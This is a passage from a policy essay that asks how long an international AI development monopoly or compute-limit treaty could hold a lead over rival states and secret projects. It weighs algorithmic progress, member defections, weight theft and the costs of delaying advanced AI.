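The best evidence for this is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They retrained older and newer kinds of language model at many sizes to see which changes had saved compute. Two changes accounted for 88% of the gain: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute in larger training runs. The total gain was about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, and the researchers projected more than 20,000-fold at 10²³.

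If most progress works this way, a secret project with a few hundred chips would benefit less from new algorithms than a laboratory with hundreds of thousands, and the usual rates would overstate the danger from small groups. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case. In the usual formula, ability equals the quality of the algorithms, *A*, times training compute, *T*, so better algorithms can raise ability without limit. In the extreme version, better algorithms help only while *A* is smaller than *T*, so ability cannot exceed *T*². An outsider with a tenth of the laboratory's compute would have a ceiling one hundredth as high.

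The same appendix gives a reason for doubt. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If a treaty stopped that growth, they would look for methods that work with few chips, and nobody knows how many such methods exist. The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the largest figure is a projection across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test the effect of better data. According to the Epoch newsletter, better data is a major cause of recent progress, since models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

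Researchers also need compute to discover and test new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute. A ban could therefore slow discovery as well as training. It would work better if it also stopped publication, as Scher and colleagues' treaty would by outlawing some kinds of research. But governments would find secret research harder to detect than a data centre.

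AI systems that do research could have the opposite effect. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI improves the software that makes it more capable, so that progress could be very rapid despite a shortage of chips. The Epoch newsletter argues that limits on compute would probably hold the loop back, but gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would bring something like a 100,000-fold gain in one year. Forethought's draft treaty tries to reduce this risk by requiring members that want to train above 10²⁷ FLOP to get the project's approval and let inspectors check that the model could not do much AI research by itself.

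### The lead the laboratory would need

To keep a one-year lead, the laboratory needs *g* times as much compute as its strongest rival can gather, and a two-year lead requires *g*² times as much. Two years is the longer of the delays that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The table assumes that the dangerous model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

| Assumptions | Rival's largest run | Rival's yearly gain | Time until the rival catches up | Compute advantage for a two-year lead |
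|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: nearly every state joins, and research and chip growth slow sharply | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 times | 10 years | 4 times (it has 1,000) |
| Middle: a secret project uses research that continues elsewhere | 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 times | 2.6 years | 36 times (it has 100) |
| Pessimistic: a large state stays out and keeps buying chips | 10²⁶ FLOP | 74 times (20 from catch-up, 3.7 from compute) | 6 months | About 5,500 times (it has 10) |
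| Automated research: a secret project gains 100,000-fold a year | 10²⁴ FLOP | 100,000 times | 7 months | 10 billion times (it has 1,000) |

Rivals would also need time to learn the methods and run the training. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that a single training run takes about three months. This delay would help the laboratory most in the pessimistic cases, where it could lengthen the lead by half, but the lead would still be shorter than a year.

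In the optimistic case, rivals' effective compute would only double each year, so the laboratory could keep its lead by doubling its own. That is far slower than today's leading companies, which increase theirs about 22-fold a year if training runs grow 3.7-fold and algorithms improve sixfold. This is the strongest form of the supporters' claim that a monopoly would not have to hurry.

The pessimistic case is a problem for MacAskill's plan, because China might not join. Counting only the growth of compute, a run ten times larger than a competitor's seemed to give a lead of 21 months. Adding catch-up progress of 20-fold a year cuts that to about six months. Recent events also suggest that such leads are fragile. In May 2026 Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading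 American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei may still have been right, because he was speaking only of hacking and benchmarks can make a follower look closer than it is.

How long a monopoly could pause depends more on whether the states with many chips have joined than on how well the laboratory is run.

### Lowering the limit and watching for breakout

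Supporters reply that a treaty's compute limit can change over time. Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower the one they proposed, and Forethought's draft lets the project change the limit as algorithms improve. To keep forbidden abilities out of reach, the limit has to fall as fast as the compute needed for them.

Lowering the compute limit as algorithms improve would work for a while. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a limit that starts at 10²⁷ FLOP would fall to 10²², about what three H100s can do in three months, after 10.5 years. At sixfold it would take 6.4 years, and at twentyfold 3.8. Long before that, inspectors would have to watch universities and small companies as well as large data centres. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore show roughly how long a ban that depends on counting chips could last. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues starts with a much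 lower limit, which leaves less room to lower it further, but its ban on research is meant to slow algorithmic progress.

Members could make the ban last longer by sharing what they know about chip sales, cloud customers and electricity use. Rented chips are fairly easy to trace because cloud companies know who their customers are, but smuggled chips are harder. The laboratory would also learn from this monitoring how close its rivals were, so it would not have to assume the worst. But as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, learning that a rival was close would tempt the laboratory to cut back on safety.

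A rival that stole the model's weights would not need to wait for better algorithms. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, warn that outsiders might steal the weights, neglect safety to catch up or even bomb data centres if they feared that the first AGI project would rule the world. They therefore propose offering countries outside the project large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Forethought's draft includes both, and excludes countries that break the rules from all trade in AI. The promises are the weak point, because they would become harder to enforce as the laboratory grew more powerful.

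### Members that leave

A member pays for the laboratory and gives up the right to train frontier models itself. If the laboratory fell behind a country outside the treaty, the member would be paying for worse AI than its rivals had. Researchers who had moved to that country would speed up its progress, and the member's own companies would press their government to let them compete again.

A large member that left would be a more dangerous rival than any secret project. Under MacAskill's plan, half the laboratory's compute would be in the United States. If the Americans left and kept that half, they would need only a twofold gain to match a model trained on all the laboratory's compute. That would take about five months if gains were sixfold a year, or three months if they were twentyfold. They would also have researchers who knew the laboratory's methods. The kill switches that MacAskill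 wants to give every founder could delay this, but a government that controls the buildings could eventually replace the chips.

One member's departure could also lead to others. Each would reduce the budget and slow the laboratory, giving the remaining members more reason to leave.

Forethought's draft gives members a strong reason to stay, because only they could buy chips at least as good as the H100. The threat of losing that access would work against Canada or Britain, which depend on foreign chips. It would work less well against the United States, whose companies design most of these chips, though the Netherlands could withhold the machines that make them. Members could also agree to keep the ban in force for several years after anyone left the laboratory. A state that wanted to race could ignore that promise too, but breaking it openly would give the others earlier warning than a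 secret project would.

### The cost of waiting

A slow monopoly would delay the benefits of advanced AI for everyone, because nobody else could legally supply it. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argues that every second of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives. But it concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, since cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

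His later paper "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026) favors less delay because it considers only people already alive, all of whom will die without a great advance in medicine. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. A laboratory with a large lead could follow that course, but a ban that kept everyone well below AGI for decades would rule it out.

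Whether a delay saves lives depends heavily on its length. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the 8.2 billion alive. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and that a disaster would kill everyone. A one-year pause would then save lives on balance only if it cut the risk of disaster by more than 0.75 percentage points. The 20-year block in *A Narrow Path* would have to cut the risk by about 15 points. People who also count future generations, or who doubt that AI could prevent most deaths, would accept a much smaller reduction.

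Supporters can reduce the losses from a slow monopoly by leaving narrow AI unrestricted, as Hausenloy and colleagues intend, so that only general frontier models would be delayed. Models already on the market would also stay useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. If they are right, much of AI's ordinary economic benefit would continue during a pause at today's level.

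Leaving narrow AI unrestricted would also preserve an industry with the chips and engineers that a breakout needs. As the compute limit fell, it would eventually cover large narrow systems, so the treaty would have to exempt them. Inspectors would then need to tell a legal biology model from a forbidden general one during training, which would require examining its data and code as well as counting its chips.
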